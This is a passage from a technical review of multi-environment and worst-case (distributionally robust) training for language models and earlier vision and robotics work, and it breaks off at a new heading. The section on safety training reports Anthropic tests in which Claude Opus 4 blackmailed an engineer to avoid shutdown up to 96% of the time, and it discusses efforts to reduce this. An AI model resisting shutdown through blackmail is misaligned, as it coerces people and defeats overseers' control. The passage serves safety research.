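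One study built two versions of the same set of environments. In one, the model reads a description of what is in front of it, and in the other it sees an image. For each version, the study trained a separate model on each environment and one model on the whole mixture. With text, the separate models averaged 70.4 and the mixed model 69.5, a relative drop of 1.3%. With images, the averages were 48.4 and 43.2, a relative drop of 10.7%. The rules were the same in both versions, so conflicting rules can't explain why the loss was so much larger with images.

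Zhu and colleagues looked for a cause in the gradients, the directions in which training on each environment moves the model's weights. If the gradients from two environments have a negative cosine similarity, a small weight update that improves performance in one tends to reduce it in the other. In the image version, several pairs of environments had strongly negative similarities.

They also trained on up to 200 image environments while keeping total compute fixed, and performance sometimes fell as the number grew. To choose a better set, they broke the model's attempts down into basic abilities, such as identifying a target's position. They then picked environments one by one, favouring those that added new abilities and penalising overlap and conflicting gradients. Training on a set of 30, which covered all 72 core abilities, could produce a better model than training on all 200.

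Similarity between environments seems to matter in negotiation too. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately in six negotiation games, including haggling over prices, job interviews and scheduling meetings, and tested each version in all six. When two games had similar structures, training in either one helped in the other. Training in a broad game with several issues to settle helped in nearly all the others, while training in games with an unusual structure didn't help in any others.

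Bad habits can also transfer. In the visual tasks of *Gym-V* (2026), performance fell most when a model had learned a default strategy that worked in its training environment but was wrong in the new one. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained to imitate agents in one harness could lose its ability to operate another, even as its knowledge of the tasks improved. Reinforcement learning largely avoided this problem.

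### One detailed environment

Training in a single environment can transfer well under some conditions. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies. To answer one question, the model may have to check an order, a warranty and whether two parts are compatible. Some searches return only the first ten results without warning that there are more.

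Surge AI, a data company, built the Corecraft environment and trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of its tasks. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a language model judged how many the answer met. After one pass through the training tasks, GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 36.8% of held-out Corecraft tasks, up from 25.4%. Its scores on tests outside Corecraft also rose.

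| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, several function calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| BFCL, simple function calls | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The average gain on tests outside Corecraft was 5.2 points, nearly half the gain in Corecraft itself. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gain outside the training environment was about a twelfth of the gain inside it. However, Corecraft's outside tests resemble its training much more than WebShop resembles a grid world, since they all involve calling software functions. For τ²-bench, Mehta and colleagues report scores only for retail, the category closest to Corecraft, and not for airline or telecoms.

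Toolathlon is the best evidence of wider transfer because it includes work such as grading assignments and managing servers. The model also became more consistent, solving 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from ten. But those 19 included none of the five monitoring tasks and none of the four tasks in the note-taking program Notion. Mehta and colleagues list scores by category only for the trained model, so it is unclear how much it improved in its weakest categories.

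Corecraft credits the transfer to the environment's quality, diversity and realism, but does not test this by training the same model in a simpler version or in several environments at once. The size of the model could matter just as much. Corecraft still shows that a developer can get some transfer without thousands of environments, at least to tests with a similar format.

### Safety training that covered only chat

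A model's restraint can fail to transfer even when its skills do. Anthropic tests its Claude models as agents in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in the safety training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its environments for teaching harmless behaviour were chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of the training that focused on alignment data, misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell only slightly and then levelled off.

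To make the training more varied, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and wrote more diverse system prompts, the background instructions a model receives before a conversation. Mixing these environments with the original chats made the model's behaviour in the agentic tests improve faster. They call the effect substantial in their introduction but "small but significant" in their results, where it appears only in a graph. The more modest description seems safer, but the experiment is still a useful example of adding breadth by changing only the setting of a request.

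Agents improved substantially even without training on dilemmas they faced themselves. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used about 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude gives carefully reasoned advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. This worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios much closer to the tests. In those scenarios, examples that only showed the model behaving well reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while examples that also discussed its values reduced it to about 3%. *SIGMA* (2026) likewise reports that training on single-turn conversations about dilemmas cut misbehaviour in similar agentic tests from 79.1% to 3.8% with fine-tuning, or to 9.0% with reinforcement learning.

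Training close to a test can also make the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios like Anthropic's and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour is inherently harder to transfer than skill. They prove, for a simple class of control problems, that the best safe policy can change far more sharply from task to task than the best policy that ignores safety. When it does, examples from some tasks are a poorer guide to the others. They also fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model to imitate either a safe or a careless teacher in customer-management software. The model learned both about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks it copied the careless teacher more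 accurately. Because the experiments used imitation, they don't show whether reinforcement learning in more varied environments would narrow the gap.

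## Earlier comparisons of averaging and worst-case training in vision, games and robotics

The language-model experiments so far varied the training environments but almost always kept an average-case objective. Researchers in computer vision and robotics had already varied the objective, mostly between 2016 and 2020. Their networks were small enough to train many times, so the researchers could compare averaging with worst-case training directly.

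### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built a test called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. A network must decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, so the network can usually get the answer from the background. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. The researchers treated each combination of bird and background as a group and fine-tuned the same network with either the average loss or group DRO. The table shows accuracy on test images.

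| Training | Average accuracy, averaging | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, averaging | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |

With standard training, both networks end up classifying every training image correctly. The loss is then close to zero in all four groups, so minimising the average loss also minimises the worst group's loss, and group DRO's reweighting has almost no effect. A network trained this way fails on new images of waterbirds on land because it fitted the 56 training examples without learning to recognise others like them.

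A strong penalty on large weights stops the network from fitting every training image. Training on average loss then lets accuracy on the rare group's training images fall to 35.7%. Group DRO keeps it at 97.5%, and most of that accuracy carries over to new images.

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO needs this kind of regularisation to beat averaging. Their results on CelebA and MultiNLI fit that conclusion better than those on Waterbirds, where group DRO was already 17 points ahead without it. With standard training, both methods had a worst-group score of 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the worst-group scores were 65.7% for averaging and 66.4% for group DRO.

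The regularised rows also exaggerate the benefit, because regularisation made averaging much worse in the rare group. When the researchers tuned each method separately on Waterbirds, averaging had a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% and an average accuracy of 97.0%, while group DRO had 91.4% and 93.5%. Group DRO therefore gained 27.7 points in the worst group and lost 3.5 points on average.

A simpler method, sampling every group equally often, achieved most of this gain, with 88.0% accuracy in the worst group. But on MultiNLI its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below averaging, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling can overemphasise a small group that is easy to memorise. Giving every environment an equal share of training could cause the same problem.

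Small groups also need a correction because training accuracy can overstate how well a model handles new examples from them. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n}$ to the loss of a group with $n$ examples. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and would add 0.03 for a group of 3,600. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2's synthetic environments average only 2.4 tasks each, so a high training score in one of them would be weak evidence that the model can handle new tasks there.

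### Domains that never appeared in training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found no comparable benefit when the test images came from a new domain. They used seven image datasets, each divided into domains, which in one dataset are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others, and compared plain averaging with eight specialised methods, including group DRO. They gave every method the same network and number of tuning attempts, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

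Averaging reached 67.0% accuracy on the held-out domains, group DRO reached 65.5%, and the best specialised method reached 67.2%. Most of the gap between averaging and group DRO came from one dataset, DomainNet, where averaging scored 41.2% and group DRO scored 33.7%. Over the other six datasets, averaging scored 71.3% and group DRO scored 70.9%.

The rule for choosing among trained networks mattered more than the training method. Averaging scored between 63.8% and 68.9% depending on this rule, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst methods under any one rule. The highest score came from using images from the test domain to choose the network, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider a valid way to compare methods. Developers of language models can get a similar advantage by choosing a checkpoint or harness by its score on the benchmark they report.

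*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a possible reason why specialised methods do no better. Many add a penalty meant to make the network generalise, but the penalty can also raise the average error on the training domains, and that extra error may carry over to new domains. Its own method reduces the penalty as far as it can without raising the average training error.

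The Waterbirds and held-out-domain results are compatible because they involve different shifts. Every Waterbirds test group also appears in training, and group DRO is designed for changes in how common those groups are. For example, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so the density ratio is about 86 for a user who sees only those images. In the held-out-domain tests, no reweighting of photographs, paintings and cartoons can produce a sketch, so group DRO's objective guarantees nothing about sketches. For a language-model developer, this supports worst-case training across environments that customers are known to use, but gives little reason to expect the same training to help with unfamiliar tools.

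Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ranked methods by their mean score over the held-out domains, which can hide a low score on one domain. On the dataset VLCS, their averaging baseline had a mean of 77.4%, above the best earlier result of 75.9%, but its lowest domain score was 63.3%, compared with 67.6% for the earlier method. Their network and training set-up differed from the earlier study's, so these scores are weak evidence about how the two methods compare.

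### How many game levels are enough?

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of breadth in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. For each game, they trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps, and tested them on new levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

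In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which a large random set includes easier levels that teach skills for the harder ones.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where finishing one level leads to the next and any failure ends the episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the games.

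Procgen is good evidence for training on many tasks within one environment. But Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so their results don't show whether training on 15 games would help an agent in a sixteenth. They also sampled levels at random, reported mean returns and did not test a worst-case objective.

The 10,000-level figure probably doesn't apply to language models. Procgen agents learn to interpret the screen from scratch, while a language model can already read instructions and tool descriptions. In the ScaleEnv experiments, going from 32 to 64 tasks per domain made little difference.

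### Random simulators and worst-case simulators

Robotics researchers often train in simulation because real robots are slow and break. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to pick them up from a cluttered table. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the network like another variation.

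This method, domain randomisation, is average-case training over a broad mixture, and here it worked in conditions the network had never seen. It varied the appearance of objects, which was the right feature to vary because it was a major difference between the simulator and reality.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, added a worst-case objective to randomised simulation. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward while its physical properties varied. Each round of training works like this:

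1. The algorithm draws many sets of physical properties, such as body mass and ground friction, and runs the current policy once with each.
2. It ranks the runs by total reward and keeps only the worst fraction ε. With 100 runs and ε = 0.1, it keeps ten.
3. It updates the policy using only those runs.

This approximately maximises CVaR over the simulated robots, and setting ε to 1 gives ordinary domain randomisation. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that training with a small ε from the start was unstable because the policy saw too few good runs to learn from, so they used ε = 1 for the first few rounds.

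In one test, ordinary policies, each trained on a robot with a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9), often fell over when the mass changed even slightly. A policy trained with ε = 0.1 on masses drawn from a bell curve around 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5, hopped well at almost every mass tested, with almost no loss in performance compared with the specialised policies.

The successful policy in that comparison had both practised with many masses and trained on its worst runs, so most of the benefit could have come from the variety alone. Comparing ε = 0.1 with ε = 1 on the same simulated robots isolates the effect of the worst-case objective. When mass, friction and two joint properties all varied, Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the policy trained with ε = 0.1 worked across a wider range of robots than the alternatives. They also report that their policies coped with changes in properties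 that had not varied in training. The theory doesn't guarantee this, although a cautious gait might help with several kinds of physical change.

### An adversary that has to be fair

In pure worst-case training, an adversary that designs the training environments can win by making every task impossible. PAIRED, the method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), avoids this by rewarding the adversary for regret instead of failure. It trains two agents in each environment, a protagonist and an antagonist, and estimates regret as the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.

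Suppose the adversary designs mazes. In a maze with no exit, both agents score 0, so the adversary's reward is 0. In an empty room, both might score 0.9, and its reward is again 0. If a maze has a long but passable route, the antagonist might score 0.8 and the protagonist 0.1, which gives the adversary a reward of 0.7. The adversary therefore looks for environments that the protagonist could solve but hasn't learned to. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to make harder ones.

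Agents trained with PAIRED did better in difficult new environments than agents trained with domain randomisation or against an adversary that minimised their reward. This result is stronger than the Waterbirds result in one respect, because the test environments were new. But PAIRED also generates the training environments, while group DRO only reweights a fixed set of data, so the benefit may come as much from better environments as from the objective. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist. If neither agent can solve a maze yet, the estimate is the same as it would be for an unsolvable maze.

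### Practising the weakest task

Corrado and colleagues applied the same idea to fixed sets of tasks. Their method, DRATS, estimates how far each task's return falls short of a target and trains the agent most often on the tasks with the largest gaps. The preferred sampling probability is proportional to $e^{\eta g}$, where $g$ is the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\eta$ sets how strongly to favour tasks with large gaps. With $\eta = 4$, a task with a gap of 0.6 has about 7.4 times the preferred probability of one with a gap of 0.1. Every task keeps at least a quarter of the probability it would have under uniform sampling, so that the agent doesn't forget it.

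On six simulated bodies, DRATS was the only method to learn both of the hardest, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. For the first 50 million steps, it spent 40% to 70% of its practice on the ant, compared with the 17% that uniform sampling gives each body. No other method gave the ant more than about 30%, and none made any progress on it. On ten robot-arm tasks, DRATS exceeded uniform sampling's final return on the three hardest within 6 million steps. On a set of 50 tasks, methods that favoured tasks with fast improvement or high estimated learning potential did no better than uniform sampling.

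DRATS also had the highest average return in all three sets. It could raise the minimum return without lowering the average, because the agent could learn every task and had practised the hard ones too little.

Corrado and colleagues then compared sampling weak tasks more often with sampling all tasks equally and giving the weak ones' returns a larger weight. The two methods are equivalent on average, but in a small grid world, weighting was slower than uniform sampling without weights. The hardest of the four tasks needed four times as much data as the easiest for an equally accurate gradient estimate, and a larger weight magnifies a noisy estimate without making it more accurate. Developers who use group DRO for reinforcement learning may therefore do better to change how often they sample each environment than to reweight its returns.

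In these experiments, agents were tested only on their training tasks and were told which task they were doing. Like the Waterbirds results, the experiments support worst-case training for known environments, but they don't show whether it helps in new ones.

### When the worst case is too severe

Satheesh and colleagues trained agents against changes in the effects of their actions, with a budget that limits how large the changes can be. They compared a fixed large budget with one that grows as the agent learns. The table shows the average return of four simulated bodies when each physical property varied at random by up to 50%. All four methods use PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

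| Body | Ordinary training | Fixed budget | Steadily growing budget | Self-paced budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 385.5 | 477.9 | 133.7 | 935.4 |
| Walker2d | 610.7 | 293.1 | 512.3 | 635.9 |
| Humanoid | 126.5 | 127.6 | 136.9 | 215.1 |
| Hopper | 415.7 | 266.5 | 412.8 | 473.6 |

The fixed budget did worse than ordinary PPO in all 30 Walker2d and Hopper tests, which also included noisy observations and random actions. With DDPG instead of PPO, it often did better than ordinary training. The self-paced budget was the best or second-best method in 154 of 180 combinations of algorithm, body and disturbance. In this table, however, its lead over ordinary training exceeds the uncertainty only for HalfCheetah. The study's "domain randomisation" method randomises the budget rather than the physics, so the results don't show whether worst-case training beats ordinary domain randomisation.

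It is also unclear why the method works. Its worst case can only reweight next states that the simulator could already produce, and Satheesh and colleagues describe the simulator as deterministic. With only one possible next state, an exact version of the method would be the same as ordinary training. The differences in the table therefore probably come from how the method approximates its objective.

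### Applying these results to language models

Of these experiments, Sagawa and colleagues' test on MultiNLI is the closest to current practice, because they fine-tuned BERT, an early pre-trained language model. With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%. Agent developers also have the group labels that group DRO needs, since they know which environment each task came from.

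Reweighting can also fail for language-model agents, because giving an environment more weight has no effect when all its prompts produce zero gradient. A model that solves every training task in such an environment may still fail on new ones if it has memorised the answers.

EPOpt's method of training on only the worst runs would transfer badly to language-model agents with pass-or-fail rewards. A hopping robot's bad runs still have different scores, so the policy can learn which were less bad. The worst tenth of a language model's rollouts will usually all be failures, and GRPO gets no signal from rollouts that all have the same reward. A developer would have to select the environments where the model does poorly instead of selecting its worst rollouts.

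The range of possible conditions is also much harder to define for language-model agents than for robots. A robotics researcher can vary a torso's mass between two plausible limits, but business software has no comparable scale, so the worst case is only the worst among the environments someone has built. A language model can write new environments, as the adversary does in PAIRED, but each one then needs a reliable verifier.

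Finally, simulated games run much faster than software-agent tasks. Procgen can execute thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, while one rollout by a software agent may take many minutes. Developers therefore have far fewer attempts to find a model's weakest environment. Suppose a model had a true success rate of 50% in each of 1,827 environments, the number DeepSeek built for V3.2, and tried eight rollouts in each. By chance, it would fail all eight in about seven environments, and a worst-case method that relied on those scores would concentrate training there even though those environments were no harder for the model than the others.

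## Language-model experiments with explicit worst-case objectives

Giving a hard environment more weight achieves little if most of its prompts produce no gradient. Ramesh and colleagues designed their algorithm, Multi-Task GRPO, around this problem. Their experiments are the most direct evidence so far of how a worst-case objective affects reinforcement learning for language models. They train one model on several families of reasoning problems, which they call tasks, and judge it mainly by its accuracy on the task where it does worst.

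### From a limit on gaps to task weights

The method starts from a compromise. It maximises average reward but does not let the rewards on any two tasks differ by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_k(\theta) - J_j(\theta)| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for all } k, j$$

Taken literally, a model could meet this limit by getting worse at its best tasks. Ramesh and colleagues work with a softer version, which is easier to optimise:

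$$\max_\theta \; \min_{z} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k J_k(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| z_k - \frac{1}{K} \right|$$

Here an adversary chooses the task weights $z_k$, which sum to one, to minimize the total. The last term penalizes deviations from equal weights. Because no weight can be negative, doing worse on a task never increases the total.

Suppose the rewards on three tasks are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The opponent moves weight to the weakest task only from tasks whose reward is more than 0.2 higher, so it takes all the weight from the strongest task and none from the middle one. The weights change from one-third each to 0, one-third and two-thirds. With $\varepsilon = 0$, all the weight goes to the weakest task, which is the ordinary worst-case objective. With $\varepsilon$ above 0.4, the weights stay equal and the objective is the plain average.

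In practice, the algorithm alternates between updating the model and adjusting the weights. Each task has a score $\xi_k$, and its weight is $e^{\xi_k}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all tasks. In the strict version, with $\varepsilon = 0$, the scores change after each training step by

$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta \, z_k \left( J_k - \sum_{j} z_j J_j \right)$$

so a task gains weight when its reward is below the current weighted average. If three equally weighted tasks have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the step size $\beta$ is 1, their weights become about 30%, 33% and 37%.

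### Why the loss is a poor guide

Group DRO sets its weights by the loss. Ramesh and colleagues use the reward instead, because GRPO's loss can be zero whether every rollout on a task fails or every one succeeds, and so can be the same for the model's worst task and its best.

The problem also occurs between these extremes, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages in any group add up to zero. With two successes in eight rollouts, the successes contribute 2 × 1.73 and the failures −6 × 0.58, which cancel out. On fresh rollouts, before the update has changed the model, the loss is therefore zero at every success rate, apart from any penalty for drifting from a reference model. The loss still works for training because its gradient is not zero.

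### Collapse onto one task

Strict worst-case weighting failed in the three-task experiment. The weight on the current worst task quickly rose to nearly 100% and stayed there until another task became the worst. One of the three tasks got almost no training after the early steps, and both worst-task and average accuracy ended up low.

To prevent this, Multi-Task GRPO replaces the reward $J_k$ in the weight update with

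$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$$

where $I_k$ is the improvement in task $k$'s GRPO objective over the latest training step and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2. One task has a reward of 0.30 and is improving by 0.10 per step, so its $s_k$ is 0.16. Another has a reward of 0.35 but has stopped improving, so its $s_k$ is 0.07. The stalled task gains more weight, although its reward is slightly higher. The reward term is still necessary because a mastered task and a hopeless one both show no improvement. A large $\lambda$ brings the method close to strict worst-case weighting, while a small one favours even progress across tasks.

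Ramesh and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equal values. With three tasks, the penalty matched the improvement term on worst-task accuracy and had higher average accuracy. With nine tasks, it did worse than the improvement term on the worst task, and a strong penalty did worse than DAPO, the recipe that discards zero-gradient prompts and draws replacements. So the evidence for the improvement term over the penalty comes mainly from the nine-task experiment.

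### Making the weights count

A task's weight determines how often the sampler draws its prompts, but many of those prompts may teach the model nothing. The ratio-preserving sampler corrects for this:

1. It uses the weights to set how many informative prompts each task should supply to the batch.
2. It draws extra prompts from tasks with many zero-gradient prompts. If a task should supply 40 informative prompts and three-quarters of its prompts are usually uninformative, it needs about 160 attempts. The method limits this multiplier to five.
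3. It discards the zero-gradient prompts and draws again for any task that is still short, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Without the sampler, the gap between intended and actual training was large. In one run, ARC, a set of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from three examples, had an average weight of about 80% but supplied only about 45% of the informative prompts.

### Three tasks: what each part contributes

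In the first experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on medium-difficulty versions of ARC, Countdown (combining numbers to reach a target) and Zebra (logic puzzles), with 72 rollouts per prompt. The table shows the effects of the adaptive weights and the sampler separately.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.0 | 30.3 |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 43.9 | 41.9 |
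| DAPO | 65.2 | 52.6 |
| GRPO with the sampler only, equal weights | 68.9 | 54.6 |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.25 | plotted only | 58.8 |

DAPO, which has no worst-case objective, accounted for 22.3 points of the 28.5-point gain over GRPO. The sampler with equal weights added another two points, and adaptive weights added the remaining 4.2. A developer who wants a higher minimum should probably start by making sure every environment supplies its intended share of informative prompts. In this experiment, that step also raised the average.

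Adaptive weights alone narrowed the gap between tasks mostly by making the model worse at the stronger ones. The two stronger tasks averaged 62.9% under GRPO and 44.9% with adaptive weights. If the same task was weakest in both runs, the reweighted model would serve a user better only if more than about 61% of their work fell in that task.

The full method avoided most of this drawback. It took about 10% longer per step than DAPO, so Ramesh and colleagues also compared the methods after 80 hours of training. At λ = 0.2, Multi-Task GRPO had an accuracy of 53.6% on its worst task and 60.6% on average, compared with 43.2% and 59.4% for DAPO. It reached 50% on the worst task in 38.6 hours, while DAPO took 98 hours.

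Small differences in these results should be interpreted cautiously. GRPO's worst-task accuracy is 34.5% in the 80-hour comparison but 30.3% in the comparison of components, although both should cover 720 steps. That difference is as large as the gain from adding adaptive weights to the sampler.

### Nine tasks and a larger model

The second experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of the same three families as nine separate tasks, with eight rollouts per prompt. At λ = 1.2, Multi-Task GRPO reached 46.3% on its worst task, about 16 points above GRPO and six above DAPO. Training on the three families one after another reached at most 41.1%, and the model lost accuracy on earlier families as it moved to later ones.

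Here, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.2 increased worst-task accuracy and lowered average accuracy. At high values, the gains were concentrated on the worst task, the hard Zebra puzzles. At low values, hard tasks as a whole gained relative to DAPO while easy tasks lost. The paper plots the averages without listing them, so it is hard to say exactly how much average accuracy fell in exchange for the six-point gain. The gain is also uncertain because each task has only 200 test problems. If the model attempts each problem once, an accuracy near 46% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

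In the third experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps on a more varied mixture of competition maths, ARC, and chemistry and physics questions. Performance was weakest on ARC.

| Training | Worst-task accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.0 |
| DAPO | 25.0 |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.05 | 33.1 |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 37.6 |

The 12.6-point lead over DAPO is the largest in the three experiments, and Multi-Task GRPO reached DAPO's final worst-task score in 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 for DAPO. Average accuracy was again lower at the higher λ. This pattern fits the theory that different models are best under each objective when tasks compete for limited training, since 150 steps is a short run.

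In a supplementary test, the researchers trained a different 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, on questions from four sciences. Multi-Task GRPO's accuracy in its weakest science was 45.8%, higher than any baseline's, and it avoided the late decline seen in several baselines. However, the researchers reported each method's results from the checkpoint with the highest worst-task accuracy, which inflates the scores for all methods.

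Every test in these experiments used problem families that the model had trained on. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method aims at robustness within the training mixture, and they leave extending it to tasks outside it for future work. They also note that the weights depend on verifiable rewards. If a verifier wrongly rejects correct answers in one environment, the method would keep moving training towards that environment.

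### Tencent's study: difficulty as the group

Most datasets don't come with useful group labels. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Panaganti, Liang and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab create groups from the model's results. For each maths prompt, they keep a moving estimate of pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts. They sort the prompts by this estimate into ten bins, from below 10% to at least 90%, and prompts change bins as the model learns.

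The paper tests two methods separately. Prompt-GDRO keeps a smoothed average of the GRPO loss in each bin and turns it into a weight that grows exponentially with the loss. It then multiplies the advantages of the bin's prompts by this weight, up to a cap of 15. It doesn't change how prompts are drawn, although the paper describes it as a sampler.

Rollout-GDRO adjusts the number of attempts (rollouts) per prompt rather than those weights. Each bin gets between two and 12 rollouts per prompt, with an overall average of four. The algorithm applies a penalty to each rollout and raises it when the average exceeds the budget. In the supporting theory, the allocation that minimises noise in the update grows with the square root of a bin's gradient variance, so a bin with four times the variance would get twice as many rollouts. Rollout-GDRO maximises a weighted average over bins, so its objective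 is not a worst-case one.

The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,100 maths problems. The table shows AIME pass@8 and average accuracy over eight attempts. AIME had the lowest scores of the six benchmarks in every run.

| Model | Pass@8, GRPO | Pass@8, Prompt-GDRO | Pass@8, Rollout-GDRO | AIME, GRPO | AIME, Prompt-GDRO | AIME, Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
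| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 14.0 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 15.6 |

The headline gains in pass@8, 10.6% for Prompt-GDRO and 10.1% for Rollout-GDRO, are relative. In absolute terms they average 6.0 and 5.7 points.

### Do these gains show worst-case robustness?

Average pass@8 is a poor measure of worst-case performance because it averages over problems and counts each problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 90% to 50%, its pass@8 falls only from almost 100% to 99.6%. If the rate rises from 1% to 10%, pass@8 rises from 8% to 57%. The measure is therefore more sensitive than ordinary accuracy to progress on hard problems, but it can hide a large loss of reliability on easier ones.

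The individual benchmarks are more reassuring, since all six improved for every model under both methods. They include GPQA, a science test outside the maths training data, where Prompt-GDRO gained 1.6 to 5.3 points. But AIME, the lowest-scoring benchmark, rose by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, while another maths benchmark rose by as much as 13.4.

Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in what they call a toy study on the MATH benchmark. GRPO scored 33.9% in its worst group, a simpler form of group DRO scored 37.7%, and Prompt-GDRO scored 39.6%. These results are the paper's only direct evidence about its stated objective. They don't report average accuracy for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the worst-group gain came with lower average accuracy.

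Ramesh and colleagues' objection to loss-based weights also applies to Prompt-GDRO. Its bins separate failure from success because they depend on pass@8, but its weights depend on the GRPO loss plus a small penalty for drift from the starting model. On fresh rollouts, the GRPO part averages zero in every bin, however often the model succeeds there. The remaining signal therefore reflects how far the model has drifted more than how badly it performs. Rollout-GDRO uses the same loss to decide which bins get more attempts.

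The distribution of weight across the bins supports this concern, but the study labels the bins inconsistently. It defines bin 0 as the hardest, with a pass@8 below 10%, yet the caption of its opening figure describes bin 0 as solved, and other captions call the high bins the hardest. The definition must be right, because prompts moved from bin 0 to the high bins as the models improved. For the 8-billion-parameter model, bin 0 had almost emptied by step 430, and most prompts were in bins 8 and 9, which a caption wrongly describes as the hardest.

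Later in training, Prompt-GDRO put most of its weight on bins 6 to 8. If a prompt's success rate is stable, those bins correspond to success on about 11% to 25% of single attempts. These problems are difficult, but not the hardest. The smallest model still had about 45% of its prompts in bin 0 at the end of training. A true worst-case method would have put most of its weight there, probably with little benefit, because a prompt in bin 0 has a single-attempt success rate of at most about 1.3%. With four rollouts per prompt, about 95% or more of the rollout groups would give no gradient to reweight.

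Prompt-GDRO therefore seems to work more like a curriculum of learnable problems than like group DRO. That may well be why it raised scores on so many benchmarks. Its sorting of prompts into ten bins is also rough. With 256 prompts per step, each prompt comes up about once in 55 steps, so after 366 steps the estimate that determines its bin is based on about seven results.

The claims about Rollout-GDRO need a similar correction. The study reports that at step 300, over 80% of the 4-billion-parameter model's compute went to bins that held less than 20% of the prompts. With an average of four rollouts per prompt and a maximum of 12, those bins could have received no more than 60%. The 80% figure probably comes from comparing rollouts per prompt across bins without accounting for how many prompts each bin contains.

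### Robust objectives outside the training data

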